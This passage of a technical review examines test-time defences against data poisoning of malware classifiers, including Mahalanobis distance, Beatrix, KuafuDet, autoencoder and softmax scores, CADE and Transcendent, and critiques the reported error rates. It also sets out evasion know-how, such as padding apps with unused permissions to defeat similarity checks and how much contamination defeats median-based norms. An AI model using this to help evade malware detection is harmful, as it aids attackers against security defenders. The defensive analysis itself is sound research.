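Checking neurons separately ignores how they normally vary together. Suppose, in the earlier example, a and b have a correlation of 0.9 among benign files, so a file with a high a nearly always has a high b. A file at (0.9, 1.4) is two standard deviations above average on both neurons, which is a normal combination. A file at (0.1, 1.4) is two standard deviations below average on a and two above on b, which hardly ever happens among benign files. Both files have benign scores, and a three-standard-deviation rule would accept both.

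Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. If z is the list of a file's activations, μ the average list for benign files and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each neuron varies and how each pair varies together, then the distance d is given by

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

By this measure, the file at (0.9, 1.4) is 2.1 units from the benign average, the file at (0.1, 1.4) is 8.9 units away, and the protected malware at (2.5, 2.4) is 11 units away. Using a single number also removes the need to set a limit on how many neurons can be unusual.

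In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) used Mahalanobis distance to find images unlike those a network had learned from. From the labelled training images, they calculated an average activation for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. In one test, they trained a network on ten kinds of object and then showed it photographs of house numbers. With thresholds set to reject 5% of images of those objects, they detected 32.5% of the house numbers using the network's confidence in its classification and 54.5% using Mahalanobis distance in the penultimate layer. Combining the distances from several layers raised this to 91.5%, and also adjusting each image slightly before measuring raised it to 96.4%.

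The gain from using several layers gives reason to doubt that the penultimate layer alone is best for malware, despite the growing shift that Nguyen and colleagues saw. But images of house numbers are very different from malware that a poisoned network has learned to pass. Lee and colleagues also tested images altered to fool a network, but neither test involved poisoned training data. Their results show that the distance can detect unusual inputs, but don't show whether it can detect false negatives caused by poisoning.

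Their formula measures the distance to the closest class, but this detector would have to measure the distance from benign files specifically. Otherwise, malware that the network passed as benign but that still has the activations of ordinary malware would be close to the malicious class and count as normal.

The covariance matrix also requires a lot of reference data. It has 5,050 separate entries for 100 neurons and 500,500 for 1,000 neurons. If the defender has fewer reference files than neurons, the matrix has no inverse and the formula must be modified. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) gives a shortage of examples as the reason for sharing one matrix among all classes. In a malware classifier, a shared matrix would mix variation among malicious files into the estimate of normal variation among benign ones. EMBER has enough benign training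 files to avoid sharing a matrix, but no one has verified that they are all free of poison.

Correcting for correlation doesn't help against poison either. If 5% of the reference files sit at the same position as the protected malware, the malware's Mahalanobis distance falls from 11 to about 4, much as its distance on neuron a did. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to estimate the average and covariance with methods that a few outliers can't distort much. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) still uses Lee and colleagues' detector for comparison, but assumes that the training data used to fit it is clean.

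### Beatrix

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector designed specifically for poisoned networks and intended to work with little reference data, some of it possibly poisoned. Beatrix uses the products of activations rather than the activations themselves. Image networks group neurons into channels, each of which responds to one pattern at many positions in the image. For every pair of channels, Beatrix multiplies their activations at each position and adds up the results. The table of these sums, called a Gram matrix, has a large entry where two channels respond strongly in the same places.

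Beatrix also calculates higher-order versions by raising the activations to a power p, multiplying them, and taking the p-th root of the sum. This gives strong activations more influence. Ma and colleagues used powers from 1 to 4 in most experiments.

Beatrix then compares the file's entries with those of clean examples from the class the network assigned to the file. For each entry, it finds the median of the clean examples and their median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance from that median. Any value within 10 MADs of the median counts as normal. For each value outside this range, Beatrix measures how far it lies beyond the limit, as a proportion of that limit, and then averages over all entries to get a score. The defender sets the alarm threshold from the scores of clean examples, for instance so that 95% of them fall below it.

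Using medians makes the norm much harder to poison. In the two-neuron example, if the benign outputs follow a bell curve, the protected malware lies about 15 median absolute deviations (MADs) from the median of neuron a. Contaminating 5% of the reference files reduces this only to about 14, whereas the distance in standard deviations fell from 10 to 4. Bringing the malware within 10 MADs would require contaminating about a fifth of the reference files.

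Ma and colleagues also objected to methods that assume a network's features follow a bell curve, because about 60% of the features in their tests did not. They compared Beatrix with SCAn, a detector that makes this assumption, on triggers that differ from image to image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Beatrix caught 99% of the triggered images and SCAn caught 29%. Their precision implies that Beatrix wrongly flagged about 5% of clean images and SCAn about 45%, which makes SCAn worse than guessing.

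Results varied more outside that test. The next table gives Beatrix's detection rate with the threshold set to flag 5% of clean inputs.

| Input | Trigger | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Reflections added to the image | 99.99% |
| Online comments | Characters replaced by look-alikes | 89.8% |
| Online comments | A generated sentence added at the end | 75.2% |
| Spoken words | A short burst of noise | 77.5% |

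Classifying comments is the task most like malware detection, because the network had to choose between two classes, toxic and non-toxic. A detector with those rates would miss between a tenth and a quarter of the induced false negatives. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it would also quarantine about 4,900 of the 98,880 benign files that LightGBM passed in the example at the start.

Beatrix used 30 clean images per class in the main experiments. It could still identify the class that the attacker wanted images assigned to with as few as eight per class, or when up to 16% of the reference images were poisoned. Identifying that class from many inputs is of little use for a malware classifier, because a defender worried about missed malware already knows that the targeted class is "benign". Thirty files would also be a poor sample of benign software, which varies far more than photographs of one type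 of traffic sign.

Ma and colleagues did not test Beatrix on malware, and part of its design does not carry over to networks like Wood's. In a multilayer perceptron, each neuron produces one number per file instead of a channel of values at many positions, so the Gram matrix in the two-neuron example contains only a², ab and b². The higher-order versions raise a and b to a power, multiply them and take the root, which gives ab again, so they add nothing unless some activations are negative. Beatrix would still flag the protected malware, whose values of a², ab and b² are all far too large. But it would accept the file at (0.1, 1.4), which Mahalanobis distance put almost nine units out, because the product of 0.14 is well within the range for benign files. Networks such as MalConv would be a fairer test because they apply the same filters at many positions in a file, much as image networks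 do in an image.

Current research on detectors of this type mostly uses images. *Combinatorial Lock for Trojan-Resilient AI Engines via Hash-Assisted Spectral Filtering* (2026) looks for the directions in the final layer's activations that a trigger dominates, and converts each input's position along them into a short binary code to check while the network runs. Such a method depends on the trigger leaving a consistent trace. Triggerless poisoning may leave none, and the activations of a single protected file could then be unusual in a way not seen in any earlier file.

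## Similarity to known malware

Comparing a file's features with those of known malware doesn't depend on the type of classifier, so unlike Wood and Johnstone's defence, it could also protect decision trees. Poisoning changes the verdict on a malicious file but usually leaves most of the file's malicious features in place. If the classifier passes a file that closely resembles known malware, the verdict should be checked. The method can't detect malware that doesn't resemble anything in the defender's collection.

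*Automated Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2017) presents KuafuDet, an Android system built around this idea. Its second check, the camouflage detector, looks for malicious apps with enough ordinary features to pass as benign.

### From suspect to training example

KuafuDet describes each app with 195 features. Of these, 175 record single items, such as a permission the app requests or a function it calls, and the other 20 record sequences of calls that make up a sensitive action, such as sending a text message. A classifier trained on these features first labels each app as malicious or benign. The researchers tried a support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary between the two classes, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which uses the labels of the most similar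 training apps.

The camouflage detector then works as follows.

1. The researchers pick reference apps by hand from those with the most clearly benign and most clearly malicious scores. For an SVM, these are the apps farthest from the boundary on either side.
2. They assume that no one has poisoned the reference apps.
3. The detector compares other apps with the references, using three measures of similarity.
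4. An app becomes a suspected false negative if any one of the three measures falls between a lower and an upper limit, which the researchers chose by experiment.
5. The system relabels the suspects as malicious, adds them to the training data together with newly caught malware, and retrains the classifier at intervals.

KuafuDet's detector also searches the training set for disguised malware, so KuafuDet is partly a cleaning method. The whole process took less than three seconds per app on a quad-core machine, fast enough to run before an app is installed.

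The assumption in step 2 is weakest for the benign references. A poisoned classifier may give protected malware a very benign score, as in the two-neuron example, so that malware could end up among the benign references. The malicious references are safer, since an attacker who only wants malware to pass has little reason to tamper with them.

Anyone rebuilding the detector would also have to guess how step 4 works. Chen and colleagues don't explain the upper limit, which would exempt an app nearly identical to known malware if taken literally. They also write that a low threshold leads to more missed malware, but if high similarity makes an app suspicious, a low threshold should lead to less.

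### Three measures and a padded app

Let A and B be the sets of features present in two apps. The Jaccard index is the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Cosine similarity treats each app as a vector and measures the angle between the two. For yes-or-no features, it comes to

C = |A ∩ B| / √(|A| |B|).

Weighted Jaccard similarity gives each feature a weight equal to the share of apps that have it. It adds up the weights of the features both apps have and divides by the total weight of all 175 single-item features, including those that neither app has.

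Suppose a known malicious app has 10 features, and a new app has 12, including 8 of those 10. The attacker then adds to the new app 20 harmless features that the known malware lacks. The last row of the table gives the share of the known malware's features that the new app has, a simpler measure that is not part of KuafuDet.

| Measure | Original app | With 20 added features |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 8/14 = 0.57 | 8/34 = 0.24 |
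| Cosine | 8/√120 = 0.73 | 8/√320 = 0.45 |
| Weighted Jaccard, all weights equal | 8/175 = 0.05 | 8/175 = 0.05 |
| Share of known malware's features | 8/10 = 0.80 | 8/10 = 0.80 |

The new app still shares all 8 features with the malware, but its Jaccard index has fallen by more than half. Padding like this takes the attacker little effort, because an Android app can request permissions it never uses.

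Padding doesn't lower the weighted measure, because its denominator is the same for every pair of apps. KuafuDet flags an app on any one of the three measures, so it might still catch the padded app. But the weights favour common features over informative ones. If 90% of apps request internet access and 5% can send text messages, sharing the first counts 18 times as much as sharing the second. Large apps also tend to score high because they have more features to share. The measure in the last row has the same weakness, since an app with every feature would match all known malware perfectly. Measures that resist padding this way therefore raise false alarms on large, harmless apps.

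An attacker can keep the Jaccard index low by padding an app with extra features, because the index can never exceed the shared features' fraction of the larger app. In the padded app that fraction is 8/32, so the index is at most 0.25 even though the known malware shares 80% of its features. Chen and colleagues argue that evading the Jaccard check is mathematically hard because the shared features must make up only a small fraction of both apps, and finding the largest set of features that meets this condition is an open problem. But a small fraction of the larger app is enough, and the attacker can use any set that works, even if it isn't the largest.

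Chen and colleagues concede that an attacker could estimate the thresholds, but reply that the reference apps are hard to infer and that the thresholds change when the references do. This would hinder an attacker who adds just enough features to get under a known threshold. In the example, two extra features are enough at a threshold of 0.5, but the attacker would need 13 if the threshold later dropped to 0.3. An attacker who had added 20 from the start would pass both times without knowing either threshold. Replacing the references wouldn't help much, unless the new ones happened to share the added features. The defender could catch the padded app by lowering the threshold to 0.2, but would then flag every harmless app with that much in common with known malware. Chen and colleagues didn't test an attacker who was trying to evade the detector, so they have no experimental evidence for their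 reply.

### Error rates with and without the detector

The researchers trained the classifiers on 16,000 apps, half malicious and half benign, and simulated three attackers. The weak attacker knows nothing about the training data and adds random features. The strong attacker knows which features the system uses, has access to the training data and can manipulate some features. The sophisticated attacker has full knowledge of the features and can manipulate nearly all of them. The table shows the share of malware that each classifier missed.

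| Attacker | SVM alone | SVM with detector | Random forest alone | Random forest with detector | Nearest neighbour alone | Nearest neighbour with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | – | 2.5% | – | 3.4% | – |
| Weak | 8.6% | 5.8% | 5.6% | 4.7% | 5.9% | 4.1% |
| Strong | 49.8% | 10.0% | 41.8% | 11.2% | 26.2% | 9.2% |
| Sophisticated | 62.6% | 12.6% | 55.9% | 14.5% | 45.4% | 11.6% |

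Against the sophisticated attacker, the detector and retraining together removed about 80% of the SVM's misses and 74% of each of the other two classifiers' misses. The SVM's miss rate was still more than twice what it was without an attack. KuafuDet was not unusually vulnerable before these defenses were added, since the same kind of attack made SVMs built on the features of three other Android systems, DroidAPIMiner, Drebin and MaMaDroid, miss between 69% and 80% of malware.

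Chen and colleagues give accuracy but no false-alarm rates. If the test set is half malicious and half benign, however, the false-alarm rate follows from the accuracy and the miss rate:

false-alarm rate = 2 × (100% − accuracy) − miss rate.

Against the sophisticated attacker, the SVM's accuracy was 64.3% without the detector and 89.3% with it. The implied false-alarm rate is 8.8% in both cases (2 × 35.7 − 62.6 without the detector and 2 × 10.7 − 12.6 with it).

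The classes are probably equal in size, but the reported counts conflict. The test set is described as having 4,000 apps, but the printed counts of 2,400 benign and 2,000 malicious add up to 4,400. Chen and colleagues left the counts unchanged in the 2018 journal version. The 2,400 is probably a misprint for 2,000, because the same table appears to allot 10,000 benign apps to training and testing combined, and 8,000 of them went to training. If 2,400 is correct, adding the detector lowers the implied rate from about 13.3% to 9.1%.

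A detector that only quarantines files can't lower the false-alarm rate, so an unchanged or falling rate is odd. With equal classes, the implied rate falls from 8.4% to 7.8% for the random forest and from 10.6% to 7.5% for the nearest-neighbour classifier. Retraining could explain this, because a retrained classifier may judge some benign apps differently. The evaluation also may not have counted benign apps that the detector flagged. Either way, the camouflage detector's own false-alarm rate can't be calculated from the results, and the 8.8% figure doesn't measure it.

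Accuracy fell from 96.4% with equal numbers of benign and malicious apps to 93.75% with 50 benign apps for every malicious one. At that ratio, labeling every app benign would be 98% accurate.

### Poisoned classifier or disguised malware?

The miss rates in the KuafuDet study don't count induced false negatives. Chen and colleagues call all three attacks poisoning, but they define an attack as a change to an app that flips a given classifier's verdict, which describes evasion at test time. Their algorithm repeatedly adds whichever feature most increases the benign score, and stops when the verdict flips or the number of changes reaches a limit. They also describe attackers who inject such apps into the training data, but don't report separately how much damage each step does.

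A real malicious app named Polaris Office requested seven permissions that it never used. After those requests were deleted, the classifier flagged the app. The requests had disguised it, and could have done so even if the training data had not been poisoned.

Assuming equal numbers of malicious and benign apps, the SVM's implied false-alarm rate is exactly 5.2% with no attack, with the weak attacker and with the strong one, whether or not the detector is on. The nearest-neighbour classifier's rate is exactly 5.0% in the same settings. Retraining on different data would normally change the verdict on at least a few of 2,000 benign apps. The constant rates could mean that only the test malware changed, or that the researchers adjusted each classifier to keep its false-alarm rate fixed. The rates rise under the sophisticated attacker, so that attack may have altered the classifiers.

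The results don't include a clean classifier run on the same altered malware. The miss rates of 2.5% to 4.9% without an attack were measured on unaltered malware, so they can't serve as that comparison. The alterations alone could explain many of the misses, as they did in Nguyen and colleagues' test on EMBER.

This also isn't targeted poisoning in the usual sense. The sophisticated attacker reportedly changes thousands of training apps, which would be at least an eighth of the set, and cuts the SVM's accuracy from about 95% to 64%. No vendor would overlook such a drop. The study also measures misses across the whole malware test set, without singling out a family or file. It therefore gives some evidence that similarity can expose disguised malware, but very little evidence that it can expose a single file the poisoning protects when the classifier otherwise works well.

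Similarity might also detect the targets of Yang and colleagues' triggerless attack. These malicious files are unmodified, so a target from a known family should still resemble its relatives. But the attacker has planted near-copies of the target that are labelled benign, so the target closely resembles both files labelled malicious and files labelled benign. A detector would need some correctly labelled relatives of the target, and would have to give them more weight than the near-copies.

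### When a false alarm becomes a label

A quarantine system that holds back a harmless app by mistake only delays it, but KuafuDet adds the app to its training data with the label "malicious". Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their process causes false positives, such as messaging apps, which are harmless but do many of the same things as malware that sends text messages. Once the system relabels a few messaging apps, the retrained classifier scores others as more malicious. Some may score high enough to serve as malicious references, and the detector will then flag apps that resemble them. The classifier's scores determine which apps can become references, so its errors can still feed back into its training data, even though the researchers describe the similarity check as separate from the classifier. They don't report error rates for each round of retraining, which would show whether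 this happens.

A related kind of system, the Android malware detector described in *DroidEvolver*, updates itself with pseudo-labels, meaning that it treats its own predictions as correct labels. Its original evaluation used 33,294 benign and 34,722 malicious apps, although malware is much rarer in practice. In *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) removed sources of bias from that evaluation and found that performance soon collapsed because "the model poisons itself". Their sturdier version, DroidEvolver++, didn't solve the problem. In a comparison in *MORPH* (2024), letting the DroidEvolver++ ensemble update itself lowered its F1 score by a further 2.65%.

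No attacker was involved in these failures. Apps changed over time, the models made more mistakes, and those mistakes became labels. KuafuDet may be less vulnerable, since it relabels apps by their similarity to references rather than directly by the classifier's score. But an attacker could exploit relabelling. Chen and colleagues assume that no one will tamper with benign apps, because an honest developer doesn't want an app flagged. However, someone else can tamper with a copy. Lan and colleagues did this to get antivirus engines to label harmless apps as malicious. If these copies received very malicious scores, they could become references, and KuafuDet might relabel the genuine apps as malicious.

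Benign files altered to look malicious can harm a classifier even when they are labeled correctly. Kozák and Jureček combined altered files from several generators in a training set of 30,000 Windows programs. At 10% contamination and a 1% false-alarm rate, the classifier caught 83.9% of malware when the altered files were benign and 86.1% when they were malicious. A similarity detector like KuafuDet's would probably relabel many of those benign files as malicious, adding wrong labels to training data that already harms the classifier.

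Researchers have proposed several ways to limit errors from self-labelling. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) sets separate confidence thresholds for malware and benign software, because malware changes faster and classifiers are less confident about it. It also trains on blends of pairs of files, called mixup, so that the model's confidence better matches how often it is right. *LFreeDA* (2025) avoids repeated self-training because errors can spread quickly. These measures address errors caused by changing software. Confidence thresholds would probably do little against targeted poisoning, which can make a classifier confident about the files it gets wrong.

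A more direct safeguard is to quarantine suspects and let analysts label them before they enter the training data. The experiments in *MORPH* support this, since adding some analyst-checked labels reduced the harm from wrong pseudo-labels. But Alam and colleagues point out that sandboxes already can't keep up with the daily volume of submissions and that human analysts are scarcer still. A similarity detector that flags too many messaging apps would fill the analysts' queue and delay the malware in it from reaching the training set.

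## Distance from ordinary benign files

Malware that resembles nothing in a defender's collection may still differ from harmless software. A detector trained only on benign files can flag a file that the classifier passed if it differs too much from those benign files. But it will also flag harmless programs that are unusual.

In *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (2020), Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues tested two such detectors on EMBER against an attack that protects one malicious file at a time.

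### Poisoning for a single file

The trigger in this attack is three extra sections, which the attacker adds to the target and to the benign training files that most resemble it. Sections are the blocks that make up a Windows program, and adding a few doesn't change what the program does.

Shapira and colleagues attacked 100 files from each of 234 malware families, for 23,400 trials. They increased the amount of poison until the classifier stopped catching the target. The classifiers were LightGBM and a neural network with two layers of 128 neurons. The table gives averages.

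| Targets still caught | Poison, LightGBM | Overall accuracy, LightGBM | Poison, neural network | Overall accuracy, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1% | 97.85% | 3.7% | 95.42% |
| 20% | 6.3% | 97.54% | 5.2% | 95.26% |
| None | 8.7% | 97.12% | 7.5% | 94.91% |

The unpoisoned models had accuracies of 97.87% and 95.72%, so complete evasion cost each of them less than one percentage point.

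The attack by Shapira and colleagues poisoned 7.5% of the training set to hide one piece of malware, which is 45,000 files in a set of 600,000. Severi and colleagues poisoned 6,000 files for a trigger that worked on many malicious programs, and the triggerless attack from 2026 used at most 100 files per target. Shapira and colleagues concede that complete success against a real vendor would take a few million files, though they think a large company or a state could manage it.

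Shapira and colleagues also don't report how the clean model classifies the altered malware, which is needed to identify an induced false negative. They compare the clean model's result on the original malware with the poisoned model's result on the malware with three added sections. Detection keeps falling as the amount of poison increases, so poisoning must cause many of the misses, but the added sections alone may cause some. A test on real WannaCry ransomware samples has the same gap. Both models detected the originals, and after 8% poisoning neither detected the altered versions.

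The results also don't show that the poisoned model passes only the target. The other malware in the tests, including files from the target's own family, didn't carry the trigger. Another malicious file with the same three sections might also have passed.

### Why checking each family fails

Shapira and colleagues targeted single files partly because they had found an easy way to catch attacks on whole families. The defender picks 20 files from each family and records how many the model catches. After each retraining, they repeat the test and raise an alarm if accuracy on any family has dropped by more than 20 percentage points. This checks the model rather than the files it passes, so it isn't a test-time detector.

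The distance check works well against family attacks because the targeted malware lies far from ordinary benign files. Poisoning 1% of the training data cut LightGBM's detection of the targeted family from 95% to 47% on average. The check found 99.23% of these attacks on LightGBM and 98.82% of those on the neural network.

The paper reports inconsistent false alarm rates. Its table gives 0.01% for LightGBM and 0.02% for the neural network, but the text gives 0.5% and 1%, and then a rate below 0.2%. With 234 families to check, a rate of 0.5% means about one false alarm every time the vendor retrains, while 0.01% means about one in every 43 retrainings. If the researchers tested each family once without poisoning, the lowest possible rate above zero would be 1 in 234, or 0.43%, so the rates in the table would require many more trials.

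The check does not work against attacks on single files. At the 20-point threshold, it detected 0.02% of such attacks on LightGBM. Lowering the threshold to 5 points raised detection to 73.45%, but it also raised the false alarm rate to 70.11%. For the neural network, detection was 79.39% and the false alarm rate was 77.82%. One changed verdict among 20 files moves a family's accuracy by five points, and ordinary retraining probably often changes one. The check also misses attacks because the target is unlikely to be among the 20 files and the classifier still catches the target's relatives.

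### Two scores for a single file

The first of the two test-time detectors uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. Shapira and colleagues trained theirs on clean benign files. It should learn to rebuild common benign patterns well and everything else badly. The detector's score is the reconstruction error,

E(x) = √((1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²),

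where n is the number of features, xᵢ is the value of a feature and x̂ᵢ is the rebuilt value. The autoencoder works from the file's features and ignores the classifier, so it could protect LightGBM as well as a neural network.

The other detector measures the classifier's confidence. A neural network with K classes produces K outputs, z₁ to z_K, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

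pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The out-of-distribution score is 1 minus the largest of these probabilities. A file to which the network assigns a 99% probability of being benign scores 0.01, and one with a 60% probability scores 0.40. The method, which comes from earlier work by Hendrycks and Gimpel, assumes that a network's largest probability is lower for files unlike those it was trained on.

The last column of the table divides the detection rate by the false-alarm rate. A detector that flagged files at random would get 1.

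| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, stricter threshold | 15.72% | 1.28% | 12.3 |
| Autoencoder, looser threshold | 20.91% | 12.83% | 1.6 |
| Softmax score | 57.29% | 20% | 2.9 |
| Softmax score | 44.21% | 15% | 2.9 |
| Softmax score | 29.77% | 10% | 3.0 |
| Softmax score | 8.14% | 5% | 1.6 |
| Softmax score | 0.02% | 1% | 0.02 |

Even the best of these settings misses more than five-sixths of the targets, and in the example at the start, it would more than double LightGBM's false alarms.

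The stricter autoencoder threshold was the largest error on any clean training file, yet 1.28% of other benign files exceeded it, which shows how varied harmless software is. The looser threshold was the error level that 90% of training files stayed below. Switching to it did more harm than good, because it caught another 5.2% of the targets but flagged another 11.6% of benign files.

Averaging over all the features may be part of the problem. EMBER files in this study have 2,381 features. Suppose the autoencoder is typically off by 0.1 on each feature of a benign file. If a malicious file has the same error on 2,361 features and an error of 1 on the other 20, its root-mean-square error is 0.135. A harmless program that is slightly odd throughout, with an error of 0.14 on every feature, gets a higher score. The trigger makes little difference either, because programs in the dataset have about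 seven sections on average, and that number commonly varies by three.

### Confidently wrong

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the softmax score catches about five of the 23,400 targets. Flagging files at random would catch about 234, roughly 50 times as many. At that setting, the detector flags only files that the network classifies with very low confidence. These include some benign files but almost none of the protected malware, because the poisoning has trained the network to classify that malware as benign.

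With two classes, the softmax out-of-distribution score of a passed file is the probability that the file is malicious, because the two class probabilities add up to 1. Quarantining files with a high score is therefore the same as giving the classifier a stricter threshold. If a poisoned classifier gives malware a very high probability of being benign, the malware's out-of-distribution score is very low.

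If the score in the two-neuron example from the discussion of activations is the difference between the network's two outputs, the average benign file scores −2.0 and has an out-of-distribution score of 0.119. The malware protected by poisoning scores −2.2 and has an out-of-distribution score of 0.100, so the detector would flag the average benign file first.

The results at higher false-alarm rates show that the attack didn't always make the network completely confident. More than half the targets scored higher than 80% of the benign files did, so the network was generally less confident about them. But to catch those targets, a vendor would have to quarantine a fifth of all harmless software, which isn't practical.

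Shapira and colleagues call the softmax score their most promising method because it beats the autoencoder at false-alarm rates between 10% and 15%. The autoencoder does better at the lower rates that a security product could tolerate. The softmax detector's false-alarm rates are also exact round numbers, because the researchers set each threshold on the same clean benign files they used to measure false alarms. The autoencoder's looser threshold should have flagged 10% of benign files but flagged 12.83%, and the softmax detector might also exceed its target rate on new files.

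They conclude that none of their detectors is reliable yet. Their suggested improvements include using the penultimate layer, as Wood and Johnstone's defence does.

### CADE

Drift detectors also rely on distance from the training data, but they use it to pick out unfamiliar files so that analysts can label them and vendors can decide when to retrain.

*CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) argues that a classifier's confidence is a poor guide to drift. Softmax probabilities only compare the known classes, so a file that fits none of them can still get a high probability for the closest match. Plain distance is also much less informative when files have thousands of mostly empty features.

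CADE therefore learns a distance from labelled files. It trains an autoencoder with an extra term, called a contrastive loss, which compares files in pairs. For a file x, its reconstruction x̂ and pairs of files whose compressed versions are a distance d apart, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ[(1 − y)d² + y max(0, m − d)²].

Here y is 0 if the two files in a pair belong to the same class and 1 if they don't. The term in d² pulls files of the same class together. The last term pushes files of different classes until they are at least m apart. λ sets the weight of the pairs relative to the reconstruction.

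To judge a new file, CADE compresses it and measures its distance from the centre of each class. It then compares this with the usual distance for that class:

A = |distance − median distance| / MAD,

where MAD is the median absolute deviation of the training files' distances, multiplied by a constant. CADE flags the file if A is above 3.5 for every class. A tightly grouped class thus gets a narrower limit than a spread-out one.

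In one experiment, Yang, Guo and colleagues left each of eight families of Android malware from Drebin out of the training data in turn, then tested whether CADE detected the missing family as new. On average, 96% of the files that an analyst would have inspected were new, and CADE detected 96% of the new files. For a plain autoencoder with the same distance rule, the figures were 63% and 88%. Shapira and colleagues' autoencoder had no contrastive training, so their results may understate what an autoencoder can do.

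That test used only malware families, however, with no benign apps. A smaller experiment included both malware and benign apps. A classifier trained on Drebin had an F1 score of 0.99 on its training data but only 0.70 on Marvin, a slightly newer collection. Adding 150 correctly labelled files chosen by CADE raised the score to 0.92, while adding 150 chosen by Transcend, an older drift detector, raised it to 0.74. CADE is evidently good at finding files that a classifier can learn from, but the experiment doesn't give a false-alarm rate for benign apps.

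CADE would need the same change as the Mahalanobis detector to catch induced false negatives. CADE flags a file only if it is far from every class, so the defender would have to use only the distance from the benign class.

*CADE* also explicitly assumes that the training set contains no mislabelled or poisoned files. In clean-label poisoning, the inserted files are labelled benign, so the contrastive loss pulls them towards other benign files. The detector may then learn, along with the classifier, that the trigger is normal.

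*Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024) also criticises CADE, because its autoencoder is separate from the classifier and can miss patterns that the classifier depends on. This separation helps when the classifier is poisoned, since the classifier's false confidence can't affect the distance. But CADE won't detect a target that is unusual only in how the poisoned classifier processes it.

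### Transcendent

In *Transcending Transcend*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) developed Transcendent, a more practical version of Transcend. It builds on conformal prediction, a statistical method that judges a new case by its rank among past ones. For a file that the classifier has passed, Transcendent works as follows.

1. It takes a set of known benign files, called calibration files, and gives each one a nonconformity score, which is higher for less typical files.
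2. It gives the new file a score in the same way.
3. It calculates the share of calibration files that are at least as atypical as the new one. This share is the p-value, also called credibility.
4. It rejects the classifier's verdict if the p-value is below a threshold, and the file goes into quarantine.

If only 20 of 1,000 calibration files are at least as atypical as the new file, its p-value is 0.02, and a threshold of 0.05 would quarantine it. Each class has its own threshold. The new file is compared with the class that the classifier chose, so malware passed as benign has to look typical of benign files to avoid quarantine. In CADE, resembling other malware would also be enough.

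The result depends on the nonconformity score, which Transcendent usually takes from the classifier. For an SVM, the most typical benign files are those farthest from the boundary on the benign side. For LightGBM-style models, the score is the model's output probability. Poisoning that gives malware a very benign score therefore makes it look like a very typical benign file. Ranking files by p-value instead of probability doesn't change their order within a class, so with these scores Transcendent has the same weakness as the softmax score. Transcendent accepts any nonconformity score, so a defender could use another measure, such as distance in a separate autoencoder.

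Transcendent handled natural drift much better than thresholds on raw probabilities did. Barbero and colleagues trained a linear SVM on Android apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years. Without rejection, its average F1 score over those years was 0.44 to 0.48, depending on how they divided the training data. The average was 0.76 to 0.95 on the verdicts that Transcendent accepted, but only 0.39 to 0.53 with thresholds on the SVM's probabilities.

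They also report that two of the three versions had an F1 score of zero on the rejected apps, and conclude that every rejected verdict would have been wrong. This doesn't follow, because F1 ignores benign apps that a classifier correctly passes. A score of zero shows only that the classifier caught none of the rejected malware, so its verdicts on rejected benign apps could have been correct.

Transcendent must have rejected at least 12,000 benign apps, more than 5% of all the benign apps in the study. It rejected about 26 apps a day on average, or roughly 38,600 over four years, and the whole dataset contains only 26,387 malicious apps. This suggests that a detector that checks only passed files wouldn't have a small false-alarm rate, though the 5% figure isn't that rate because it includes benign apps that the classifier had wrongly flagged as malware.

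### New software or poisoned software

If new benign files come from the same distribution as the calibration files, a threshold of 0.05 quarantines about 5% of them. A new compiler or a popular new programming framework can raise that rate by making thousands of harmless programs look atypical at once. Distance alone does not show whether a file is atypical because it is new or because an attacker has protected it.

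Barbero and colleagues found that the share of benign apps Transcendent rejected stayed relatively stable from 2015 to 2018, while malware changed a lot. They conclude that changes in malware cause most of the loss of accuracy. If that holds elsewhere, false alarms should at least be predictable. But a stable rate can still be high, and Windows programs may not have changed at the same pace as Android apps did in those years.

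CADE can also mistake new variants of known families for new families. When FakeInstaller was the family missing from training, CADE flagged all of its files, but 18% of the files it flagged belonged to known families. Many of these came from two families with few early examples and many later variants. In a test on 20,613 Windows malware files from a security company, some new variants of known families were farther from the training data than new families were. A benign-only detector could likewise flag new variants of harmless programs.

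The 2021 KASTEL bachelor's thesis *Detecting Adversarial Malware Examples as Concept Drift* argues that Android malware altered to evade classifiers resembles drift, based on how CADE responds to it. If so, a drift detector would be useful against tampering, but its alarms would be harder to interpret.

The choice of reference files makes this worse. Defenders can put the most trust in benign files collected before any attack began, but new software will look unusual compared with them. Recent files cover new software but may include poisoned ones. In Shapira and colleagues' attack on the neural network, about one in seven of the benign training files would carry the trigger. If the reference files had the same share of poison, the formula for contaminated averages implies that a file with the trigger could be at most about 2.4 standard deviations from the mean on any feature that the trigger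 sets. It could still stand out on its other features.

To decide which files to quarantine, the defender only needs to tell malicious files from harmless ones, not poisoned files from new ones. CADE can help somewhat by listing the features that put a file far from its nearest class. For one app from the FakeDoc family, it listed 42 of 1,340 features. Many of them involved reading and sending text messages, which FakeDoc uses to sign victims up for paid services. If a file that the classifier passed as benign had a list like this, an analyst would have good reason to look at it closely, while a list of features typical of a new compiler would be less worrying.

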